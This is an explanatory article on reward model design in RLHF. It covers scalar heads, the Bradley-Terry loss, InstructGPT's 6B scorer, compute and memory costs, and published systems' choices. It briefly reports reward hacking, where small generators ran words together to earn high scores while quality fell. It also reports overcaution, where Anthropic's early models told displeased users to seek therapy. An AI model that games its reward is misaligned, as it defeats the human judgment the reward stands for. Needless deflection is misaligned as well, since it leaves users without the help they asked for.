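# Reward model architecture in RLHF: reusing the generator or training a smaller scorer

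## What is a reward model, and what has to be decided when building one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they would pick, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. The reward model scores answers in place of people because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model tries, which is far more text than people could read.

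Engineers have used several kinds of network as reward models: the language model itself with a small addition, a full-size copy of it, a larger network, or a much smaller one. The best-known small reward model is from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was used to train a language model with 175 billion.

### The three steps of RLHF

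A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a list of dates and a remark about the weekday on which 2009 began.

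Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. People write example answers, and the model trains on them with the pretraining objective, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is called the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.

The second step is to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took about 33,000 prompts, sampled several answers to each, and had contractors rank them. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training batch.

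Reinforcement learning comes last and uses another 31,000 prompts, which need no human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A team can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

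The reinforcement learning step uses up to four networks. The generator, which most papers call the policy, is the language model being trained.

| Network | What it does during reinforcement learning | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Writes answers to prompts | Yes |
| Reference model | Gives its own probabilities for the same answers, which show how far the generator has drifted | No, it is a frozen copy of the generator from before RLHF |
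| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Value model (or critic) | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes, but only some algorithms need one |

The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both are usually transformers that output numbers. The reward model learns from human comparisons and then stays fixed, while the value model learns from the generator's latest answers and their rewards, so its targets change whenever the generator does. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model from the reward model's weights, so their choice of reward model also affected the value model.

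### Building a scalar reward model

The standard design is the scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Almost all of it is an ordinary language model.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers and ends with a hidden state for that token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. In a language model, an output layer (the unembedding layer) converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, an engineer removes the output layer and puts a linear layer in its place. This new layer, the scalar head, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant:

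score = w · h + b

If the hidden state *h* holds 4,096 numbers, the head adds 4,097 parameters to a network that may have billions. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) initialized the head with random numbers in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, their open reproduction of an early OpenAI summarization project. The scores are therefore meaningless at first, although the layers underneath already process language well. Training adjusts those layers along with the head.

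The head could produce a number at every token, but only the number at the last token is used as the score. In this kind of transformer, each position has access only to the text up to that point, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Engineers normally end each answer with a special end-of-text token and take the score there. Huang and colleagues printed the numbers at every position for one short summary. The numbers began at −4.87, stayed negative for most of the text, reached 0.24 at the closing question mark and came to 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Only the 0.65 is a reward, because the training loss was not applied at the other positions. An answer that breaks off without the end token has no defined score, and Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1.

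What remains is to make the scores agree with people's choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that item A beats item B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to the item's score, that chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

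P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes the pairwise loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here *x* is the prompt, each *y* is an answer and *r* is the reward model's score. Suppose the model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler preferred that answer, and 1.31 if the labeler preferred the other one, which the model had given a 27% chance. The gradient also grows with the error, because it is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. This factor is 0.27 when the labeler prefers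 the higher-scoring answer and 0.73 when the labeler prefers the other.

If we add 5 to both scores, they become 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. The loss therefore doesn't determine the zero point, and Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one by hand, shifting all scores so that the human-written example answers averaged 0. Every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the loss also wouldn't change if the scores of all answers to one prompt went up by 5 and those of all answers to another went down by 3. This means a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily a better answer than a tax explanation that scores 1.

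Giving each answer a single score also assumes that people's preferences are transitive. If labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all of those preferences. Lambert notes that measured preferences may well be intransitive in this way, and describes the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation.

### Training against the score

The generator does not simply chase the highest score. Most RLHF systems subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and they measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The training program estimates it from the answers that the generator has just sampled:

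reward = r(x, y) − β × [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the generator gives the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.05, so an answer that is four times as probable under the generator as under the reference model loses about 0.07 points.

Two algorithms are commonly used to turn rewards into weight updates. One, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the reward an answer earned with the value model's prediction. It makes the answer's tokens more probable if the reward was higher than predicted and less probable if it was lower. PPO also limits each update. In Huang and colleagues' setup, it stopped pushing a token's probability once that probability had moved about 20% in the intended direction within a batch.

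Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 would get +1, +1, −1 and −1. (The arbitrary offset between prompts cancels out here; under PPO the value model has to learn it.)

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from the generator, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no reinforcement learning and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure to test reward models, since a better one should pick better answers from the same set.

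A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a generator can learn to exploit the differences between the two. Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Huang and colleagues observed this in two of their smallest generators. Both had drifted far from their starting models, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85, and both received higher rewards than other runs even after the KL penalty. Their summaries ran words together into strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

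GPT-3.5 served there as a gold evaluator, a fixed model that stands in for human judgment so that researchers can measure true quality cheaply. In some experiments, the gold evaluator also labels the comparisons used to train the reward model. Researchers can then measure "true quality" exactly within the experiment, but the findings apply outside it only if the gold evaluator behaves enough like people.

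A much simpler test is also available, called static accuracy, which measures how often a reward model picks the preferred answer on a fixed set of comparisons it has not trained on. Random guessing would score 50%, but 100% is not a sensible target because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a side experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some groups of labelers. The models' accuracy was 72.4% for those labelers and 69.6% for labelers left out of the training data. The test is static because its answers never change, whereas the answers a reward model has to score in RLHF shift as the generator learns.

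### The four decisions

The recipe above leaves the architecture open in four places.

The first decision is how large to make the scorer. The pairwise loss does not involve the generator, so the scorer can have a thirtieth of the generator's parameters, the same number, or several times as many. It only needs to receive the generator's text and return a score.

The builder must also decide which weights the scorer starts from. Tens of thousands of comparisons are far too few to train a transformer from scratch, so every practical reward model starts from a pretrained language model. This may be the SFT model that also becomes the generator, a smaller or larger model from the same family, an unrelated model from another developer, or a reward model already trained by someone else. Size limits the choice, so a 6-billion-parameter scorer cannot start as a copy of a 175-billion-parameter generator.

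A reward model can start as an exact copy of the SFT model without sharing weights with the generator as they run. From its first training step onward, it is an independent network, so updating the generator doesn't change the score for a given answer. If the two share layers, updating those layers to improve the answers can also change the scores.

The last decision is the form of the output. A scalar reward model gives a number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning first. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, which contains instructions, the user's question and two answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by a letter for the winner or a third letter for a tie. Reinforcement learning still needs a number, so the training program has to convert the verdict, for instance by counting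 a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Each answer also needs another to be compared with, unless the prompt asks for a grade on a single answer. Some scalar designs give several numbers per answer, such as a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning.

With these decisions in view, "reusing the generator as the reward model" turns out to be ambiguous. It can mean at least four things:

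- Copying its weights. The SFT model's weights serve as the starting point for a separate scorer, as in the recipes of Ouyang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. Two full networks then exist side by side.
- Sharing its layers. One stack of layers carries two output layers, one for the next token and one for the score, and training for either job can change the common stack.
- Reading its hidden states. The generator runs as usual and a small add-on network takes its hidden states as input. Training the add-on leaves the generator untouched, but the add-on's input changes whenever the generator does.
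- Prompting it as a judge. The generator receives a question about which answer is better and replies in text. This needs no new layer and, in the simplest version, no extra training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also reuses the generator, but needs no separate scorer. It trains the generator on the human comparisons with the same pairwise loss, replacing the scalar head's output with β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). This reward measures how much more probable an answer y is under the generator π than under the reference model π_ref, so anyone who has both models can compute it for any answer.

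## Why did InstructGPT use a small reward model, and what did that save?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three, so it was more than four times the size of the smallest generator and about a twenty-ninth the size of the largest. The value model also had 6 billion parameters in every run.

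In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, which Huang and colleagues later reproduced, the reward model and the value model were the same size as the generator. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe generators of up to 6.7 billion parameters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Matching the sizes for the largest InstructGPT model would have put four networks of 175 billion parameters into one training run.

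### OpenAI's reasons

Ouyang and colleagues tried reward models with 175 billion parameters (175B), which could reach a lower validation loss (the pairwise loss on comparisons outside the training data) than the 6B models. But their training was less stable, and the team made this a bigger problem by also using the reward model's weights as the starting point for the value model. The 6B models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights.

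A 175B reward model and a value model of the same size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO required. Using the same reward model for every generator made the experiments easier to interpret, because a better reward model could not explain any advantage the 175B generator had over the 1.3B one.

Ouyang and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments with 6B and 175B reward models, the 6B models "led to equally strong PPO models", but they give no table or win rates. The quality of the 175B reward models in those experiments is also unclear. If their training was unstable, they may have performed well below what their size allows, and the result would be weak evidence that a 6B reward model can match a well-trained 175B one.

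Ouyang and colleagues describe the reward model's starting weights in two ways. In the main text, the reward model starts from the SFT model with its output layer removed. In the appendix, the final reward model starts from a 6B GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. They say this choice was mostly historical and report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. So the reward model used to train InstructGPT did not start as a copy of any of the generators, even the one of the same size.

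### How much accuracy was there to gain?

A smaller reward model is a disadvantage only if a larger one would score responses more accurately, and disagreement among labelers limits how accurate any reward model can be.

Customers submitted 26,584 of the roughly 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data to OpenAI, and labelers wrote the other 6,623. Each prompt had four to nine ranked answers, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties.

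An answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. With shuffled pairs, the model would update on that answer eight times in one pass over the data, and Ouyang and colleagues attributed the overfitting to these repeats. Keeping a prompt's pairs in one batch replaces the eight updates with one. It also saves compute, because the model scores each of the nine answers once and those scores are reused for all 36 pairs. Handling the pairs separately would require 72 scoring passes.

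The loss is averaged over each prompt's pairs, so a ranking of nine responses does not count six times as much as a ranking of four. Even then, the team could go through the data only once, because further passes quickly made the validation loss worse. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the 6B reward model's accuracy at 72.4% for labelers in the training data and 69.6% for labelers left out of it. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which two labelers agreed with each other, but that doesn't necessarily mean a larger model couldn't have done better.

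The ceiling could be higher than 72.6%, however. Suppose that a share *p* of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair. The best possible reward model always picks that answer, so it matches a randomly chosen labeler with probability *p*. Two randomly chosen labelers agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one:

P(two labelers agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If *p* is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means that *p* is about 0.84, and a perfect reward model would score 84%. If all labelers instead agree on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55%, agreement is still about 72.6%, but no reward model could score higher than that. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two. The most a 175B reward model could have gained on the familiar labelers is therefore somewhere between almost nothing and about 11 percentage points.

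The lower validation loss at 175B hints that there was still some room for improvement in accuracy, but the loss can also fall when a model's probabilities become better calibrated, even if it picks the same answers.

There are two other reasons not to compare these percentages too closely. Dropping ties removes some of the closest calls from the reward model's comparisons, and the agreement rate may include them. The paper also uses "held-out labelers" for two different groups. The 69.6% refers to labelers from the main team, whom the researchers split into five groups, leaving one group out of training at a time. The other group was hired separately, without a screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, but they were not part of the accuracy experiment.

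Agreement rates were similar in the summarization project, which covered a single task rather than InstructGPT's broad mix. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and their labelers agreed with them on 77%.

### Why the value model was small too

A trained reward model already scores finished answers, so a value model that starts from its weights only needs to learn to predict that score before the answer is finished. The drawback is that the two networks must be the same size.

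There is some independent evidence that the head start helps. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a framework for testing RLHF methods on simulated human feedback, reports that starting the value model from the reward model worked much better in preliminary experiments than starting it from the SFT model. The comparison measured how far PPO could raise the reward model's score, not how much people liked the answers. Huang and colleagues also started their value model from the reward model, and cite earlier work in which this improved the first updates and reduced the generator's drift.

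InstructGPT initialized its value model from the reward model, so a 175B reward model would have required a 175B value model, which PPO trains throughout the run. If the reward model's training had been unstable, the value model would also have started from poorly trained weights, and its predictions guide every update to the generator.

A team can choose different sizes for the reward model and the value model. For example, it could use a large reward model with a small value model, and train a second, small reward model only to provide the value model's starting weights.

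A small value model has risks, though. *PVPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, describes value models as typically as large as the generator. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), replacing the full-size value model with a single small one gave worse results, but using two small ones worked better. A 14B generator trained with two 1.7B value models outperformed one trained with standard PPO when training reused answers from slightly older versions of the generator.

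Another remedy is to give the value model privileged evidence, which is information the generator does not have while it writes. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) tested this with value models smaller than the generator. On two base models, the small value models' predictions explained 65.5% and 63.2% of the variance in actual outcomes, compared with 44.6% and 56.4% for full-size value models in ordinary PPO. The generators trained with the small value models also gave more correct answers than those trained by any competing method.

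These recent experiments used reasoning problems, mostly with rewards from checking the answer, so they do not directly test a value model that predicts human preferences. InstructGPT used a single value model far smaller than its largest generator, and Ouyang and colleagues reported no loss from doing so. Starting the value model from the reward model may have helped. InstructGPT's answers were also at most about 1,000 tokens long, and the final score is probably easier to predict when it is never many tokens away.

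### The compute saved

A common rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) helps estimate the saving. For a network with *N* parameters, a forward pass (running text through the network once) takes about 2*N* operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6*N* operations per token.

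For each token of an answer, RLHF needs the following work from the generator and the reference model:

| Work per answer token | Operations | With a 175B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator writes the token | 2*N* | 350 billion |
| Reference model reads it | 2*N* | 350 billion |
| Generator trains on it | 6*N* | 1,050 billion |
| Total | 10*N* | 1,750 billion |

The reward and value models add to this compute. A reward model with *M* parameters processes each token once, which takes 2*M* FLOPs. A value model of the same size uses another 2*M* to make its prediction and 6*M* to train on the token. Together they use 10*M* FLOPs per token, so the percentage they add to the total equals the size of one scorer as a percentage of the generator's size. GRPO has no value model, so it needs only the reward model's 2*M*.

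| Scorers for a 175B generator | Reward model | Value model | Added in total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B, with a value model | 350 billion | 1,400 billion | 1,750 billion | 100% |
| 6B, with a value model | 12 billion | 48 billion | 60 billion | 3.4% |
| 175B, without a value model | 350 billion | none | 350 billion | 20% |
| 6B, without a value model | 12 billion | none | 12 billion | 0.7% |

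With PPO, using 6B scorers cuts the total by 48%, from 3,500 billion operations per token to 1,810 billion. With GRPO, it cuts the total by 16%, from 2,100 billion to 1,762 billion. The value model accounts for four-fifths of the computation in full-size scoring. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) derives general formulas for the compute and memory each algorithm needs, and in these too, PPO and GRPO differ only in the value model's passes and memory.

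The calculation ignores the prompt, but all the networks also have to read it, so including it would change the percentages little. The calculation also ignores the part of the attention mechanism's cost that grows with the length of the text. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, this part is relatively small when the hidden state contains more numbers than a twelfth of the context length. For InstructGPT's context of about 2,000 tokens, that threshold is about 170 numbers, and models of this size have hidden states of several thousand.

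Training on the same batch repeatedly matters more. Ouyang and colleagues trained on each batch of answers once, while Huang and colleagues went over each batch four times. Under PPO this leaves the percentages unchanged, because the generator and the value model both train four times as much. Under GRPO the generator's training takes four times as much compute, but the reward model scores each answer only once, so a full-size reward model adds about 7% instead of 20%.

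Counting operations also understates how long the generator takes to write. It produces one token at a time, so a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes, and the hardware spends much of that time moving weights from memory rather than calculating. A scalar reward model reads the finished answer in a single pass, though a reward model that writes out its reasoning loses this advantage. Besta and colleagues point out that the reward, reference and value models can also run at the same time on separate hardware, so the scoring stage takes only as long as the slowest of them. A full-size scalar reward model would then require more machines but would hardly lengthen the run.

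For the final 175B InstructGPT model, even the PPO saving was smaller than the table suggests. PPO made the generator worse on some public benchmarks. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, with eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. The generator trained on all of this text, but the scorers didn't need to process any of it.

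Full-size scorers would have added at most about a sixth to the computation for the 175B run. Ouyang and colleagues report that the run took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). It used 256,000 sampled answers, and a prompt and its answer together could have at most about 2,000 tokens. If every pair had been that long, full-size scorers would have needed about 10 petaflop/s-days. The increase would probably have been much smaller, because the prompts averaged only 166 tokens.

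Training a 175B reward model wouldn't have taken much compute either. The prompts in the comparison data averaged 199 tokens. If the answers were about as long and every prompt had nine of them, one pass over the data would take about 1.5 petaflop/s-days at 175B and 0.05 at 6B, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The saving was still useful, especially in runs without the pretraining text, because the team had to repeat PPO many times to find good settings. But compute alone doesn't seem to rule out a full-size reward model.

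### The memory saved

Memory was probably the harder constraint. Ouyang and colleagues stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, kept a more precise 32-bit copy for the updates, and trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that stores two running averages for every parameter. If the gradients also have 16 bits and the averages 32, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 for the weights
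- 2 for the gradients
- 4 for the 32-bit copy of the weights
- 8 for Adam's two averages

A frozen network needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter.

| Role of the network | Bytes per parameter | At 175B | At 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training (generator or value model) | 16 | 2,800 GB | 96 GB |
| Frozen (reference or reward model) | 2 | 350 GB | 12 GB |

A 175B generator and its reference model take up 3,150 GB of memory. Adding a reward model and a value model of the same size doubles that to 6,300 GB, while 6B versions add 108 GB, or 3.4%. With 80 GB of memory per processor, the full-size setup would need at least 79 processors and the 6B setup at least 41. Without a value model, a 175B reward model adds 350 GB (11%), while a 6B one adds 12 GB (0.4%) and fits easily on one processor.

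These totals are minimums. The generator also needs working memory while it generates text, and a network in training must store the intermediate results of its forward pass for the backward pass. Storing these results adds to the extra memory that a large value model needs compared with a large reward model. Training only a small set of added weights, called adapters, and freezing the rest can reduce the totals considerably.

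A frozen network is also easier to fit in memory. Because it never changes, engineers can store it at lower precision, run it on other machines or move it off the GPUs when it is idle. Huang and colleagues, working at a much smaller scale, moved the reward and reference models to main memory for their 6.9B runs, even though they had eight H100 GPUs per machine. The value model is harder to move because PPO keeps updating it. According to Besta and colleagues, memory is a large part of why recent reasoning systems often use GRPO, which does without a value model.

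### Which of the reasons apply without a value model?

Without a value model, most of the argument from stability no longer applies. Ouyang and colleagues objected to unstable 175B reward models because these made poor starting points for the value model. A team that doesn't need one can train several reward models, keep the one that does best on validation data and freeze it. Each failed attempt uses a small fraction of the compute of the reinforcement learning run.

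The compute and memory argument for a small reward model becomes much weaker but does not disappear. A full-size value model accounts for 80% of the operations and 89% of the memory that full-size scoring adds. The reward model itself accounts for the remaining 20% and 11%.

Best-of-*n* sampling is an exception. It uses no value model, reference model or training, so the only computation besides scoring is generating the answers. A full-size reward model therefore doubles the operations per token, while a 6B one adds 3.4%. If a company uses best-of-*n* to answer its users' questions, it runs these extra operations on every request.

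Using one reward model to score several generators makes comparisons as clean under GRPO as under PPO. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep the reward model fixed across an experiment, and a 175B model would serve this purpose as well as a 6B one if they had enough compute.

The claim that 6B reward models trained equally strong generators doesn't depend on a value model, although OpenAI tested it only with PPO. If it holds generally, a larger scalar reward model wastes compute and memory. Otherwise, even a modest improvement in the generator might justify a larger one, because a GRPO run with a 175B generator could switch from a 6B reward model to a full-size one with only about 19% more operations and 11% more memory.

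## What have other published systems chosen?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's largest generator with a reward model one twenty-ninth its size, which is unusual. Other developers have mostly used a reward model the same size as the generator or, when the generator was small, one several times larger.

In the oldest system compared here, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). OpenAI followed it with a larger summarizer and then InstructGPT. In 2022, Anthropic described a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web for evidence, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Meta released its chat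 models with *Llama 2* in 2023.

The more recent open recipes are from NVIDIA. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training small reasoning models in two sizes, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a successor. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is an example of a closed commercial model.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 and its reward model are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table shows the number of these "active" parameters in brackets.

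| System | Generator | Reward model | Reward model's starting weights | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774M | 774M | The generator's pretrained model | Number | PPO |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 1.3B, 6.7B | Same as generator | SFT model | Number | PPO |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 6B GPT-3, fine-tuned on public datasets | Number | PPO |
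| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 13M to 52B | Same as generator, or 52B | Pretrained model with extra preference training | Number | PPO; best-of-*n* while collecting data |
| Sparrow, 2022 | 70B | 70B | Chinchilla, the generator's pretrained model | Number for preference, "Yes" or "No" for rules | A2C; best-of-8 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 7B to 70B | Several sizes | Llama 2 chat model | Number | Filtering, then PPO |
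| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | 8B, 14B | 72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Number | GRPO |
| *Gemini 2.5*, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Text | Reinforcement learning, algorithm not disclosed |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026 | 30B (3B) | 235B (22B) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Written reasoning, scores and a ranking | GRPO |

Each row shows a design that worked well enough to publish, but not how an alternative would have performed. Few developers report training the same generator against several reward models. Ouyang and colleagues did so in preliminary experiments, and Anthropic and NVIDIA ran fuller comparisons.

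### Reward models as large as the generator

Ziegler and colleagues started the generator and the reward model from the same pretrained model because a reward model needs to understand language. In some runs, they kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 more times. Each time, they started from the original pretrained weights and added a new random head, so none of the generator's reinforcement learning updates carried over to the reward model. Their labelers picked the best of four answers, and the loss compared all four scores at once. With two answers, this loss would be the pairwise loss.

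Stiennon and colleagues started the reward model from the SFT model, which had already learned to summarize. They also gave the value model separate weights from the generator's so that its early updates couldn't partly destroy what the generator had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic's team trained models of seven sizes, each about four times as large as the one before, and used every size both as a generator and as a reward model. Even at the same size, the generator and reward model differed because they were trained differently. The generator first learned to behave as it did when prompted with dialogues showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The reward model had an extra stage, called preference model pretraining, before it trained on the project's own comparisons.

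In one set of runs, each generator trained against a reward model of its own size. In another, all seven generators trained against the 52B reward model. The team concluded that larger reward models are harder to exploit. But nearly all the comparisons were between answers written by 52B models, so the smallest generators wrote text unlike most of the text the reward models had been trained on, and some of their runs became unstable.

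Anthropic also used the 52B reward model for best-of-*n* sampling while collecting data. A 52B model usually wrote 16 answers, and the reward model chose which one to show. By the operation counts used for InstructGPT, writing and scoring 16 answers takes about 32 times as much computation as writing one. The crowdworkers noticed the slower conversations, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

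#### Sparrow's shared layers

DeepMind trained two types of reward model for Sparrow, both from Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. The preference model gives each answer a number. The rule model reads a dialogue and one of Sparrow's rules, then predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether Sparrow broke the rule. The training program uses the probability of that word as the score, so the rule model is a simple generative reward model.

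Keeping several 70B networks in memory at once would have been expensive. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, DeepMind's solution was to freeze Chinchilla's bottom 64 layers and train only the top 16. The generator, the reference model and three reward models all used the same frozen layers, and each had its own top 16. Five separate networks would have had 400 layers between them, while this arrangement needs 144:

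64 shared layers + 5 × 16 separate layers = 144

This is about 36% of the weights. The shared layers never change, so updating the generator doesn't change the score of any given answer, but each network can adapt only a fifth of its layers to its task.

DeepMind trained Sparrow's generator with A2C, an older algorithm than PPO. A2C also uses a value model, but it doesn't limit the size of each update in the same way. DeepMind tried a more complicated algorithm, V-MPO, and found that it needed more compute without significantly improving performance.

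The finished system could also use the reward models when it answered a user. Sparrow wrote four answers without searching and four based on search results, and the program showed the one with the highest combined score:

combined score = σ(preference score − average preference score) × geometric mean of the probabilities that the answer follows each rule

Suppose an answer scores one point above average on preference and follows two rules with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Its combined score is 0.73 for preference times 0.6 for the rules, or about 0.44. An answer with an average preference score that follows both rules with probability 0.95 gets 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, and ranks higher. A likely rule violation can therefore outweigh a clear advantage in preference. DeepMind saw this reranking as a complement to reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute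 during training but adds none to each answer.

#### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A refusal can be both the safest answer and the least helpful one, and Meta's team suspected that this tension would make a single model less accurate.

| Accuracy on Meta's own test sets | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
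| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model was 7 points better than the safety model on helpfulness, but the safety model led by less than 2 points on safety. The safety gap was larger for pairs in which one answer was significantly better, where the safety model picked the right answer 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

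During PPO, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as possibly risky or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers.

Anthropic trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Earlier in that project, many generators told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Anthropic thought training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, partly because of how it had collected the data. In the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer, so the data included few very good responses to harmful requests.

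For most of the project, Meta used its reward models to select training data through best-of-*n* sampling. The 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model selected one, and Meta trained the 70B model on the selected answers as in supervised fine-tuning. Meta added PPO only in the last stage.

Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 generators on answers that the 70B model wrote and the reward model selected. A 7B model could therefore benefit from a large reward model without a new round of scoring. The filtering also made the third version of the 70B generator worse at rhyming, so Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

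Meta's larger reward models were more accurate than its smaller ones when trained on a similar amount of data. The team always scored answers with its best reward model, so that model was probably one of the largest, about the same size as the 70B generator.

### Larger reward models for small generators

Wang and colleagues trained 8B and 14B generators against a 72B reward model. They found that RLHF was stable only if the reward model generalized well, and that larger reward models generalized better to answers unlike those in their training data. Smaller ones scored answers more on style than on overall quality.

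The compute requirements look very different from InstructGPT's. NVIDIA used GRPO without a KL penalty, so there was no value model or reference model. The 8B generator needs 16 billion operations to generate each token and 48 billion to train on it. A 72B reward model needs 144 billion to process it. If the reward model processed every token, the total would more than triple, from 64 billion operations per token to 208 billion.

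The increase was probably smaller in practice, because when the generator reasoned before answering, the training program passed on only the final answer. A response could be up to 12,000 tokens long, and the final answer may have been only a small part of it.

The memory requirement is easier to accept, because a frozen 72B reward model needs about as much memory as an 8B generator in training. The reward model's weights take about 144 GB, and the generator takes about 128 GB, assuming 16 bytes per parameter.

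Developers often make a generator small so that it is cheap to run for users. That is no reason to make the reward model small, because users never run it. One reward model can also train several generators, as NVIDIA's did.

NVIDIA's 72B reward model also started from a different generation of models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, while the generators started from Qwen3 base models. Wang and colleagues had tried building reward models on finished Qwen3 reasoning models. At 14B, the reward model built on Qwen3 scored 91.7% on RewardBench, a public test of static accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the one built on Qwen2.5. With Qwen3's thinking mode on, the score was only 46.4%. The team suspected that training for mathematics and code had made Qwen3 less suitable for judging general preferences. The comparison did not test the generators' own starting weights, which had not had that later training.

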